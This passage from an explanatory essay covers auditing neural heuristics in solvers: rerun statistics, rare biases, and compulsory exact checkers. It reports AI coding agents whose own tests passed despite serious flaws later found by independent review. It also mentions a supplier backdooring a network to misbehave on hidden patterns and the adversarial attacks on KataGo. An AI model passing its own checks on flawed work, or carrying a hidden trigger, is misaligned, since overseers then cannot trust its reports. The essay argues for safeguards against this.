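Even then, counting changed schedules can miss a bias. Two heuristics might both produce a different schedule on almost every run, but one might give a certain pilot the night shift half the time and the other hardly ever. The auditor also needs to count how often each person receives each outcome, as Chang and colleagues did for patients.

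### How much the reruns can rule out

Suppose an auditor makes 300 independent reruns and no answer changes. If the true rate of change is p, the chance of seeing no change is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 0.99%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could still be about 1%. A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of reruns:

| Reruns with no change | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
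|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The same limit applies to Chang and colleagues' 300 runs. A patient whom the solver never selected could still have had a nearly 1% chance of being selected in each run.

The calculation assumes that the reruns are independent. If a solver always does the same thing with the same seed, running it 300 times with that seed provides no more evidence than running it once. Even with new seeds, 300 reruns of one problem show little about other problems. If an auditor runs 30 problems with ten seeds each and the effect depends mainly on the problem, the evidence is closer to 30 reruns than to 300.

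Random testing also tends to miss rare effects. If a heuristic gives a biased answer on one problem in 10,000, a sample of 300 problems has only a 3% chance of including such a case. KataGo's vulnerable rings arise naturally so rarely, by David Wu's estimate, that 300 ordinary games would more likely than not include none.

Targeted effects are even harder to detect. If a supplier has altered the network to misbehave only on a certain pattern of constraints, and the auditor's problems never contain that pattern, rerunning them will never reveal the misbehavior. The auditor would have to search for such patterns deliberately, as the attackers did with KataGo, or use a tie-breaking rule that leaves the solver no choice.

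### Is checking the right safeguard?

Kong and colleagues argue that an exact check should be compulsory for networks that solve problems with strict constraints. Their argument covers problems whose constraints someone can write down, where checking takes little computation and violations have serious consequences. In their design, every output from the network must pass the check, which the network can't bypass or overrule. If an output fails, the network gets a description of the error and tries again. After a set number of failures, an exact solver takes over.

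Kong and colleagues argue that the check will still be needed as networks get larger, because even 99.9% accuracy doesn't show whether a particular answer is right, and a Sudoku check takes less than a millionth of a second. They also argue that letting a language model call a solver isn't enough, because such models sometimes skip the call or ignore its result.

Philipp applies the same principle to the whole process of writing and checking software. AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs for the checkers, and a person reviewed only the specifications. In several cases, the agents' own tests passed, but independent reviews or further tests then found a serious flaw in the code or its specification. Philipp concludes that only checks the agents cannot influence count as evidence. A solver's answer counts only if a verified checker accepts its certificate, and a result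 of "not certified" does not show whether the answer is right or wrong.

The objection is that such checks cover only correctness and leave the decisions as opaque as Chiatti and colleagues found them. Kong and colleagues write that when a network guides an exact solver, unfamiliar problems reduce only the solver's efficiency. But when computation is limited, a less efficient solver can fail to return an answer, and their exact solver may also run out of time. Their claim also leaves out the network's effect on which solution is selected, so a kidney programme could pass every check and still exclude the same patient each month.

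The checks can cover some of these effects, but only if people state what they want. Once a kidney programme adopts a published random order, selecting the wrong patient becomes an error that a checker can detect. Kong and colleagues also suggest labelling each result to show whether it passed the check, came from the exact solver or remains uncertified. If users also counted the uncertified results, they would know how many answers were missing and could test whether another heuristic finds them.
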